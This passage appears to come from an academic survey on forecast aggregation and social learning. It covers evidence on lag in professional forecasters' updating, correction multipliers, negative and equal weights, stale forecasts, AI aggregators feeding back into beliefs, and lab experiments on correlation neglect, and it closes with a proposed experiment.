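The best-known data come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey with around 40 participants. For inflation between 1969 and 2010, the 2010 version of the paper gives b = 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, and the published article gives 1.2. A coefficient of 1.23 implies a weight of 0.45 on new information, close to the 0.47 of the running example. Under the other model, it implies that forecasters update every six to seven months on average. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

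The theory also implies that the current and previous forecasts should have equal and opposite coefficients if they enter the regression separately. The estimates, 1.24 and −1.27, were consistent with this. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices had each predicted forecast errors on their own, but not once the regression included the forecast revision. Unemployment still predicted errors, which the theory does not explain.

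Later estimates suggest that b changes over time. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) reports 1.01 for inflation from 1970 to 2019, but only 0.11, with a standard error of 0.22, if the sample starts in 1983. For output growth the coefficient falls less, from 0.72 to 0.51. Tabor, in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, reports work with Roman Frydman that gives 1.12 for the 1970s and 0.07 for 1980 to 2019. When they estimated the break dates from the data, the coefficient was significantly positive only between 1972 and early 1974. *Inflation Expectations in Japan* (Zhai and Yoshida, 2026), which uses an index combining the expectations of households, firms and experts, finds no lag while inflation was near zero and a clear one after 2022.

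The simple model predicts the reverse. If shocks to the state became smaller while signals stayed equally noisy, forecasters should rely less on new signals, and b should rise. Cutting the innovation variance in the running example to a quarter raises b from 1.14 to 3.1. In 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko did report slower updating as the American economy became calmer after the mid-1980s, but the later estimates for inflation don't show this pattern.

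Hajdini and Kurmann offer an explanation that doesn't involve lag. If the economy sometimes switches between regimes, perfectly informed forecasters will allow for a switch that may not come, so their errors over any few decades will look predictable in one direction or the other. Whatever the reason, an editor who had used a multiplier of 1.2 for inflation since the 1980s would have overshot most of the time.

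### Individuals overreact while the mean underreacts

The same regression can test each forecaster against their own revisions. A forecaster who uses their own information correctly should have a coefficient of zero, even if that information is poor. A negative coefficient means that people who raise their forecasts tend to raise them too far. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression for both mean and individual forecasts on 22 series of forecasts for American economic and financial variables. For the mean forecast, the coefficient was positive in 17 series, and significantly positive at the 5% level in 9. For individuals, it was negative in 14, and significantly negative in 8. For nominal GDP, it was 0.56 for the mean and −0.22 for individuals.

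These findings are compatible because each forecaster overreacts to their own signal but doesn't react at all to anyone else's. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the running example, this would raise the weight on a new signal from 0.47 to 0.70. If the state rises to 12 when everyone expected 9, the mean forecast moves to 11.1, which is closer to 12 than before but still too low.

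Overreaction of this kind helps the editor. Suppose forecasters exaggerate the news in their announcements but prepare each new forecast from their unexaggerated estimate. Each forecaster's error variance then rises from 0.936 to 1.14, but the error variance of the mean forecast falls from 0.368 to 0.116.

The evidence that individuals overreact is less settled than the evidence that the mean lags. Forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates show individual underreaction in the same data, and Fuhrer finds that underreaction is the most robust feature of individual responses in three surveys, including this one. Hajdini and Kurmann note that the sign of the coefficient depends on the sample period and on how researchers treat outliers. Typing errors could produce a negative coefficient, since a forecast mistakenly entered too high raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo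 and colleagues checked for this by predicting errors from revisions of forecasts for a different date, and still found overreaction.

### How much a correction gains

With 40 forecasters, moving the mean forecast by 1.14 times its revision would reduce the error variance in the running example from 0.382 to 0.05. Measured gains have been smaller. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite work by Crowe, who found that the correction would have cut the squared error of average forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. *Beating the "pros" with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (Alves, Carvalho and Areosa, 2026) reports a cut of about 50% for forecasts of the current quarter's inflation between 2006 and 2023, but results similar to the survey average at longer horizons.

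Much of the difference comes from the forecast horizon. A correction can only remove error in the estimate of the current value, but forecast error also includes the effect of future shocks. In the running example, the same correction reduces the error variance of a forecast three periods ahead from 2.67 to 2.49, or by 7%.

The other limit is that forecasters read the same news, so their signal errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.25, the mean forecast of a very large group has an error variance of 0.51. Moving the mean by 1.14 times its revision lowers this only to 0.50, because the full correction also magnifies the shared error. The regression would give a smaller coefficient, 0.58, even though each forecaster still puts a weight of 0.47 on new signals. Correcting by 0.58 times the revision lowers the error variance to 0.37. The regression coefficient b is therefore a good guide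 to the editor's correction, but it can understate how slowly individuals update. Coibion and Gorodnichenko tried an estimation method that avoids this problem and got nearly identical results.

Alves and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a model of inflation as a trend plus shorter-lived components. They estimate it from monthly prices as well as the survey, so some of their gain may come from the price data. They also let the degree of rigidity, which is λ or 1−w, vary with the horizon. It is near zero for the previous quarter's inflation and reaches 0.81 beyond two quarters ahead, and they strongly reject a common value.

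They also derive a test for when a correction is likely to help, and it doesn't require estimating the rigidity. Forecasters have to disagree enough to show that they hold different information, but not so much that their forecasts are unreliable. The limits on disagreement depend on how much inflation varies and on the error variances of individual forecasts and of the mean.

### What everyone knows counts too heavily

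The mean has a similar fault even if the quantity is fixed and people forecast only once. Suppose ten analysts estimate a commodity's average price next year. All have read a public report with an estimate of 80 dollars, which has error variance 16, and each has a private signal with error variance 32. The report is twice as precise as a private signal, so each analyst gives it a weight of 2/3. If the private signals average 86 dollars, the mean estimate is 82 dollars.

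Someone who had all the information would count the report and each of the ten private signals once. The report is worth two private signals, so it would get a weight of 2/12 and the estimate would be 85. This estimate has an error variance of 2.7, compared with 7.5 for the mean. Adding analysts hardly reduces the mean's error, because the report keeps its weight of 2/3 in the mean however many there are. Kim, Lim and Shaw made this point in 2001 about the average of stock analysts' earnings forecasts.

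The correction moves the mean away from the shared information:

corrected estimate = mean + k × (mean − public report), with k = (n−1)R/(n+R),

where n is the number of analysts and R is the number of private signals that the report is worth. Here k is 9 × 2/12 = 1.5, and 82 + 1.5 × 2 = 85. With one analyst k is zero, and in a very large group it approaches R.

Often the editor doesn't know what the shared information is. Palley and Soll proposed in 2019 also asking people to predict the group's average answer. An analyst expects the others' private signals to centre on the analyst's own estimate, and expects everyone else to have read the report. In a large group the average prediction would therefore be 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 82 = 80.7. This lies between the mean estimate of 80 and the report's 82, so it shows whether the shared information moves the mean up or down.

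The cautious version of the method moves the mean away from the predicted average by the distance between them, from 82 to 83.3. In a very large group, this reduces the error variance from 7.1 to 3.2. Moving three times as far would remove the report's error, but the editor would need to know how precise the report is relative to the private signals. If the editor overestimates this relative precision, the correction goes past the best estimate.

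### Negative weights and equal weights

An editor with records of past errors could instead choose a separate weight for each forecaster. The formula for these weights is the same one Bayesian agents use in a network, and it can also give negative weights here. In a network, negative weights cancel old information. Suppose forecaster A's errors have variance 1, B's have variance 1.5, and their correlation is 0.9. The best weights are 1.35 on A and −0.35 on B. When A and B disagree, the truth tends to lie on the opposite side of A from B.

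| Pool | Error variance if the correlation is 0.9 | Error variance if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1.35 and −0.35 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 1.18 | 1.05 |

If the correlation is 0.9, the negative weight lowers the error variance by only about 4% compared with using A alone. If it is 0.7, the same weights raise the variance by 19%. An estimate from ten past forecasts could easily be 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.7, since its standard error would be about 0.16. Many practitioners therefore forbid negative weights. In this example, that rule would mean using only A, which is never far from the best choice.

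High correlations like these are common. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the correlation between American professional forecasters' errors as significant, using data on unemployment, output, industrial production and consumer prices.

Estimating weights adds error even if they all turn out positive. With normally distributed errors, a forecast pooled using weights estimated from T past periods for K forecasters has, on average, (T−1)/(T−K) times the error variance of one pooled using the best weights. The median participant in the Survey of Professional Forecasters stays for about 16 quarters. With 16 quarters of records for five forecasters, the factor is 15/11, or 1.36, so estimated weights do better than equal ones on average only if the best weights have an error variance at least 27% lower than equal weights. With ten forecasters the factor is 2.5, and with 16 or more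 the formula for the best weights can't be applied to the records.

Equal weights don't need to be estimated, and they are close to the best when forecasters are about equally good, as professional economists seem to be. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite findings that the mean consistently beats any individual forecaster, and that the top forecasters in one period are no more likely than others to be the top forecasters in the next. A sensible compromise is to weight everyone equally and estimate only one number, such as the multiplier on the revision of the mean.

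### Discounting old forecasts

The forecasts in a pool may also have been made at different times. In the American survey, most participants revise their forecasts every quarter, and only 2% leave their GDP forecasts unchanged. But in a forecasting tournament, where people give probabilities for events over weeks or months, many enter a forecast and rarely update it.

Suppose each forecaster in the running example publishes only every fourth period, with a quarter of them publishing each period. In a very large group, averaging everyone's latest forecast, with old ones carried forward at ρ, gives an error variance of 1.39. Averaging only the newest quarter gives 0.368. Even a single fresh forecast, with an error variance of 0.936, is more accurate than the average of the whole group.

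Old forecasts can still be useful, but their best weight depends on how many fresh ones there are. If the editor has one fresh forecast and one that a different person made a period ago, the best weight on the old one is 0.19. With two of each, the best weight on the old pair is about zero. With ten of each, it is −0.69, and the error variance is 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the fresh ten alone. The weight becomes negative because, when there is little noise left to average out, the old forecasts are more useful for measuring how far the fresh ones lag.

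Tournament organisers usually do no more than give older forecasts less weight. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has used a rule that keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 or so forecasts have half the total weight.

Atanasov and co-authors tested such methods in 2017 with more than 2,400 participants who forecast 261 geopolitical events. Prices in a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, were more accurate than the simple mean of forecasts that other participants submitted directly. But forecasts from people working in teams beat the market through the combined effect of three adjustments: the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the resulting probabilities.

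### When contributors read the published figure

In the cases so far, the forecasters haven't seen the pooled figure. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters can read last quarter's mean before they submit their forecasts, though they don't know the current one.

Suppose the editor in the running example publishes the plain mean every period, and each forecaster starts from last period's published mean instead of their own last estimate. This recreates the large network of Bayesian agents, so each forecaster's error variance falls from 0.936 to 0.821. However, the mean's error variance rises from 0.368 to 0.484, because all the forecasters now rely more on the same past figure.

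The editor can avoid this by subtracting the last figure's share from the new mean and publishing the corrected figure, as agents with a remembered number do in a network. With 40 forecasters and independent errors, the corrected figure has an error variance of 0.05, and contributors who read it reach an error variance of 0.684, close to the last-state benchmark of 0.667. The gain is smaller if their signals share errors.

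Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this feedback for AI systems that learn from what people write and that people then consult. They add one aggregator to a DeGroot network. Each agent gets a single private signal at the start, and the truth never changes. In each period the aggregator keeps a share c of its previous output and takes the rest from current beliefs:

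new output = c × old output + (1−c) × weighted average of agents' beliefs.

The weights in the average are called training weights, and they represent each agent's share of the training data. Each agent then gives some weight to the aggregator's output and the rest to its neighbours, as in the DeGroot rule. The agents eventually agree, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far this consensus is from the plain average of the original signals.

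The main case is a population with a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own group. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. Without an aggregator, the majority's signals get 0.778 of the influence on the consensus instead of 0.667, a gap of 0.111. The next table adds an aggregator whose training weights match the groups' sizes.

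| Weight that agents give the aggregator | Gap, fast refresh (c = 0.1) | Gap, slow refresh (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in both groups | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 0.187 | 0.094 |
| 0.9 in the majority, 0.05 in the minority | 0.138 | 0.041 |

The aggregator helps at either refresh speed if both groups use it equally. If one group relies on it much more than the other, refreshing it quickly makes the consensus worse than having no aggregator. For example, if mainly the minority relies on it, the majority keeps its own views, the aggregator picks them up, and the minority adopts them in place of its own.

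Their main theorem concerns a designer who doesn't know how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the aggregator. If c is above a threshold, some range of training weights improves on the network without an aggregator in every case. Below the threshold, practically no choice of weights does. The threshold can be high. In the example, if the majority almost ignored the aggregator and the minority consulted almost nothing else, the training weights in the table would help only if c were above 0.94.

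Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by the feedback between beliefs and training data, which is weaker when the aggregator responds slowly. In their formula, the consensus approaches the aggregator's first output, an average of the raw signals, as c approaches 1. A slow aggregator therefore helps by preserving the original evidence, which the network distorts.

For the same reason, refreshing the aggregator slowly cannot make up for bad training weights. If both groups rely on the aggregator equally and the majority's share of the training weight exceeds π²/(π²+1), where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, the aggregator always makes the consensus worse, and the harm grows with segregation. For a majority of two thirds, this limit is 0.8. Favouring the minority in the training weights can help when people rely on the aggregator only a little, but only at intermediate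 levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups influence each other too little to limit the aggregator's effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare specialised aggregators with a general one on two topics, each known to only one group. Giving each topic an aggregator trained only on the informed group improves the consensus on both topics compared with no aggregators. A single aggregator with the same training weights for both topics does worse than the specialised ones on at least one of them. The assumptions favour this result because uninformed people start with a belief of zero, which the network averages in as if it were evidence, so a source that leaves those people out is bound to look good.

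The advice to refresh slowly depends on the truth being fixed. In the running example, an aggregator that sees the exact state every period but keeps 90% of its old output, discounted by ρ, has an error variance of 2.36. This is worse than using one raw private signal. If the aggregator keeps only 10%, its error variance is 0.01.

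## How people weigh each other's estimates

Most experiments on how people combine estimates use questions whose answers don't change. These experiments can't measure lag, but they can show whether people notice that their neighbours' estimates share a source. People in a group tracking a changing quantity also need to notice this to remove old information.

### Following the majority in small networks

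Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Seven people formed a network, and each saw a map of it. The experimenters picked one of two bags at random. One held five yellow balls and two blue, and the other held the reverse, so a private draw from the chosen bag pointed to the right one with probability 5/7. In each round, everyone guessed which bag it was after seeing all their neighbours' earlier guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average. Villagers earned 100 rupees for a correct guess in a randomly chosen round, which with a small participation fee came to just under a day's wage.

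When there are only two possible guesses, people who follow the DeGroot rule repeat last round's majority guess. The rule's predictions differ sharply from those of Bayes' rule in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If all the members of a clan follow the majority, then once they agree, they never change their minds, even if they are wrong. The table shows how often people behaved in ways that Bayesians would not if everyone were known to be Bayesian.

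| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan keeps a wrong guess that Bayesians would have dropped | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person reacts to a neighbour who sees nothing they don't see themselves | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A person who could work out what most signals showed changes their guess anyway | 94.5% | 60.0% |

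The percentages cover only cases in which the two theories disagree, and the figure for student clans rests on just 33 cases. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also fitted a model in which some people are Bayesian and the rest follow the majority. The best-fitting share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% among the students (standard error 18 points), so the students' share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 85%.

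*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects the theory behind the second row. A better-informed neighbour's guess is a round old by the time anyone can copy it, so a person who hears the same news from someone else may do better to use it at once than to copy. Copying is sure to be best only if the neighbour sees more than the person and more than each of the person's other neighbours. The correction changes the prediction for one position in the experiment's three networks and does not affect the empirical results.

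### Reports that share a source

Network games are complicated, and people may make mistakes in them for many reasons. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes a simpler experiment, without a network or other people. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated ten unknown numbers from computer-generated signals and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent signal. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw A's signal and three reports, each of which was the average of A's signal and one of the others. Everyone knew how the reports were calculated, so the two groups had the same information.

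In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and the plain average of these is 9.88 because A's signal enters all four. The right answer is half the sum of the three reports minus half of A's signal, or 13.75 − 6 = 7.75. A's signal therefore gets a weight of −½, although it is as accurate as any other signal. The same kind of subtraction removes old information from neighbours' estimates.

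The median answer was 9.1 in the second group and 8 in the first, and the groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. In Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the second group's median is 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average. Most people were near one end or the other, so some did subtract, at least implicitly, while many simply averaged.

Tripling the pay made people think for longer but left the median at 0.65. The amount of information mattered much more. With only two computers and one report, the mistake disappeared, though the report was then itself the right answer. Adding two redundant reports to this easy version, without making the calculation harder, moved the average answer 0.34 towards the plain average. Another version of the original task gave people shared-source reports in some rounds and independent signals in others, which drew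 their attention to the difference and moved the average answer 0.25 towards the correct one. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic but often don't notice that they need to.

The size of the mistake varies between groups of participants, but its direction was always the same. When Enke and Zimmermann repeated the original task but let people start whenever they had finished reading the instructions, the median was 0.24, and in a slightly different design it was 0.39. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, estimate that their participants neglected correlation almost completely.

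Experience may not correct the mistake quickly. In the task with signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, the true number was 10, so the plain average happened to be closer than the correct estimate.

### Does anyone use negative weights?

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, looked for subtraction among people who see one another's estimates. Each of their 168 students at University College London received a private signal, the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Students had to enter the sum of their own signal and all signals from earlier periods. This sum changes as signals arrive, but no signal goes out of date, so the problem resembles learning about a fixed quantity.

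In one treatment, people moved one at a time and saw all earlier entries. The right strategy was to add one's own signal to the latest entry, and people did this in about three quarters of entries. They earned £18.25 on average, and would have earned £16.99 by entering only their own signals.

In the other treatment, four people moved at once in each of six periods, so people from period 3 on had to subtract to avoid counting earlier signals more than once. In one game the first four entries were −8, −10, −6 and 6, which add up to −18. Each person in period 2 should add their own signal to −18, so the total of their four entries counts the first four signals four times. A person in period 3 should therefore add up the period-2 entries and subtract three times the sum of the period-1 entries. The period-2 entries added up to −72, so the calculation gives −72 + 54 = −18. The true sum of the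 first eight signals was −10, and the calculation missed it because two people in period 2 had made mistakes. Two of the four people in period 3 added up all eight earlier entries, which gives −90, and entered −98 and −96 after including their own signals. One subtracted correctly but entered −12 instead of −4 because of the period-2 mistakes.

Across all games, 35% of period-3 entries matched the correct strategy and 21% added up everything. In periods 4 to 6, where the correct weights on the sums of earlier periods are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, 10% of entries matched the correct strategy and 23% added up everything. So some people do use negative weights when the reason for them is fairly easy to see, but too few did to affect the average. When Eyster and colleagues regressed period-3 entries on earlier ones, the weight on period-1 entries was 0.09 instead of −3.

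By period 6 the typical entry was more than 500 away from zero, while most of the true sums were between 10 and 70 away. People earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. People who reasoned correctly also did badly. In period 6 of the game described above, one participant applied the correct formula to the earlier entries and got −2,046, the worst estimate of the game, because the formula is correct only if everyone before has also applied it.

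Subtraction is less risky in the running example with signal variances of 1.5 and 3. Suppose only one agent in the unlimited group subtracts and the rest are naive. The naive agents give their own signals the same weights as agents who know last period's state, so the +5/−4 rule still gives the one agent exactly that state. If that agent is in the better-informed half, its error variance is 0.60, compared with 0.787 for the naive agents in that half. It needs to know how much weight each half gives its own signals, but it doesn't need anyone else to subtract.

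### More neighbours and worse guesses

Extra neighbours can make people less accurate if they neglect shared information, as happens to naive agents in the running example once a group has more than four members. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested a prediction of this kind with 1,040 online participants. In each sequence, 40 people took turns guessing which of two directions the computer had chosen. Each had a private signal that was enough to guess correctly 69% of the time. Each person saw each earlier guess with probability 25% in the 130 sparse sequences and 75% in the 130 dense ones.

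Dasaratha and He had announced in advance that they would compare the last eight people in each sequence. Those eight were right 77.9% of the time in the sparse version and 73.3% in the dense one, a significant difference (p = 0.024). The gain over the private signal was therefore about twice as large with fewer neighbours. If everyone had been Bayesian, the last eight would have been right at least 96.8% of the time in the dense version, leaving almost no room for the sparse version to do better. The naive model predicts about 88% for the sparse version and 78% for the dense one, which ranks them correctly but is too high for both.

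A follow-up experiment with 624 people supports the explanation. The first 32 people in each sequence saw only their own signals, so their guesses were independent. Later people who saw about a quarter of these guesses were right 68.2% of the time, and those who saw about three quarters were right 72.5% of the time. Seeing more neighbours therefore helped when their guesses were independent. But the people who saw fewer guesses did slightly worse than they could have done using only their private signals, partly because nearly a fifth of the early guesses went against the guesser's own signal.

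### How much weight people give their own signals

People who copy too readily from a crowd can also be reluctant to abandon their own signals. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should* (2010) pooled 13 experiments in which people took turns guessing between two possibilities. The average player contradicted their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, though any odds above 1:1 should have been enough. When contradicting the signal was the better choice, players did so less than half the time.

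Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should*, find a smaller bias than Weizsäcker did. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants knew it from the instructions. Errors in these estimates can make unbiased players look biased. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true reliability and a similar collection of 30,683 decisions, and put the threshold at a 61% chance that the signal was wrong, or odds of about 1.6:1. People contradicted their signals in 60% of the cases where they should have, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid in these cases. Hossain and Okui also find that people give too little weight to aggregated information about others' actions.

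These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Eyster and colleagues, whose participants relied far too much on others when four people moved at once, because the tasks differ. In the adding game, participants only have to judge how often each signal has been counted, not how reliable it is. In the guessing games, they weigh a signal they have seen themselves against the judgement of strangers who may have made mistakes. A person can give each stranger's judgement too little weight and still fail to notice that many strangers are repeating the same information.

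When a group follows a moving state, the two mistakes can partly cancel out, and moderate overweighting of private signals helps later agents. Suppose a signal is correct two times in three, so the odds in its favour are 2:1. A person who contradicts it only when the odds against it reach 1.6:1 is treating it as roughly 1.6 times as strong as it is. Weizsäcker's threshold of 2:1 implies a factor of 2. The table applies these factors to naive agents with identical signals in the unlimited group of the running example.

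| Overstatement of own signal's precision | Own-signal weight | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.917 |
| 1.6 times | 0.44 | 0.806 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.813 |
| 3 times | 0.60 | 0.904 |

With either measured factor, naive agents would be slightly more accurate than Bayesian agents in equilibrium, whose error variance is 0.821. This is partly a coincidence, because if signals had an error variance of 8 instead of 2, naive agents would have to overstate their precision about threefold to reach the best common weight. The calculation also applies a bias measured in guessing games to a different task, so it shows only that the bias is of a helpful size, not that real groups benefit from it.

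The participants in Dasaratha and He's experiment did not benefit from relying on their own signals. They went against those signals only 37% as often as the naive model predicts, and the last eight people were less accurate than the model predicts in both versions. When the answer is fixed and people have only a few neighbours, relying on one's own signal mostly wastes information.

### When the environment changes

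Alatas and co-authors (2016) asked households in more than 600 Indonesian communities to rank one another from poorest to richest, and mapped who was connected to whom. Wealth changes over time, so a household's knowledge of others can go out of date. Using data from within communities, they fitted a model in which households pass on what they have heard and ignore the overlap between reports. The model then predicted how accuracy would vary between communities with different networks. Communities whose networks the model rated as better at spreading information also gained more from a programme in which residents chose who should receive aid. The study is good evidence that networks carry information about a changing quantity, but weak evidence that people ignore overlap, because the model assumed that they do.

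Almaatouq and co-authors (2020) asked online groups of 12 to estimate the correlation shown in a series of scatter plots. Some people received clear plots and others noisy ones, and halfway through the experimenters reshuffled who got which. Groups whose members could see how others had scored and choose whom to follow adapted to the reshuffle, and their collective estimates could be more accurate than those of their best member. People moved their links towards those who were doing well, and accurate people were less influenced by others' estimates.

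Rewiring lets people find good sources without negative weights, much like listening only to the better-informed half in the running example. But each scatter plot had its own answer, so earlier estimates contained nothing that people had to discount or subtract. The experiment shows that people can track who is well informed, but not whether they can separate new information from old.

In a third kind of study, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) let 699 people choose repeatedly between slot machines while seeing how many others had chosen each one. Partway through, a different machine became the best. People copied more when the task was harder and when the group was larger, and large groups facing hard tasks were the most likely to herd. This fits models with two actions and a changing state, in which a population can stay with an old choice after a different one becomes better. But a choice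 between machines doesn't show how much weight a person gives to each source.

None of these three studies measured how much weight people gave to neighbours' estimates of a quantity that changes every period. Professional forecasters do follow such quantities, but surveys don't record what information each forecaster had seen.

### A test of the signal-diversity prediction

To test whether people can use differences between their neighbours' signals, an experiment needs a state that keeps changing, private signals of known precision, and numerical estimates that neighbours see a period later. With numbers from the running example, twenty participants could track a state with persistence 0.9 for 40 periods. In one version, all signals have an error variance of 2. In the other, half the participants have signals with an error variance of 1.5 and half with 3, and everyone knows who is in which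 half.

Comparing the accuracy of the two versions would be a poor test, because even if everyone were a perfect Bayesian, the average error variance would fall only from 0.826 to 0.791. Each version would need more than 8,000 independent estimates for this difference to reach two standard errors, and estimates within a group are not independent.

The weights themselves are much more informative. In the online appendix, Dasaratha and colleagues show how to estimate them from recorded estimates if the state later becomes known. In the notation of the running example, agent i's estimate is

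estimate(i, t) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × ρ × estimate(j, t−1) + wᵢθ(t) + error.

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight person i puts on neighbour j's estimate, wᵢ is the weight on i's own signal, and the error comes mainly from noise in that signal. Regressing each person's estimates on last period's estimates and the current state recovers the weights. This works for any rule with constant weights, so it doesn't require assuming that people are Bayesian.

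With 20 participants, 40 periods are too few to estimate a separate weight for each neighbour, but enough to estimate two averages, one for each half of the group. The table gives the weights that each theory predicts when signals differ.

| Participant | Own signal | Better-informed half's average | Less-informed half's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, better informed | 0.46 | +1.01 | −0.47 |
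| Bayesian, less informed | 0.30 | +1.31 | −0.61 |
| Naive, better informed | 0.42 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| Naive, less informed | 0.26 | +0.49 | +0.25 |

The two theories predict different signs for the weight in the last column, and their predictions are 0.66 apart. If we pool the ten better-informed participants over 40 periods and require weights to add up to 1, the standard error of that weight is about 0.11. For a single participant it is about 0.34, which is too large to classify people reliably. Experimenters can reduce the standard error by using the private signals they gave participants in place of the state, as Dasaratha and colleagues suggest for cases where signals are observable. The only remaining error then comes from the person's own departures from a constant rule.

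A laboratory experiment also avoids a problem with the published method, because the computer records exactly what the neighbours saw. Noise in a neighbour's recorded estimate enters both the explanatory variable and the error term, which biases an ordinary regression however long the records are. Dasaratha and colleagues allow the recorded estimates to contain such noise, yet state that the regression is still consistent, meaning that it finds the true weights given enough data.

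Their appendix goes on to recover each agent's signal variance. Once we have the weights and the table V of error variances and covariances, the only unknown in

Vᵢᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ WᵢⱼWᵢₖ(ρ²Vⱼₖ + 1) + wᵢ²σᵢ²

is σᵢ². With field data, this could identify the best-informed member of a network. In an experiment it is a check that people used their signals as a constant rule implies. It can't show that they are Bayesian, because the equation holds for any constant weights. For that, the researcher has to compare the estimated weights with the ones that would have been best given V.

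Other experiments suggest two further variations. The first would replace the other 19 participants with computers that use known weights, as Enke and Zimmermann did with their reports, so that doubts about other people's reasoning couldn't explain why a participant doesn't subtract. The second would show some participants 19 separate estimates and others only the averages of the two halves. The calculation is nearly the same, but Enke and Zimmermann found that people overlook shared information more often when they receive more messages, so participants who see two averages should subtract more often.
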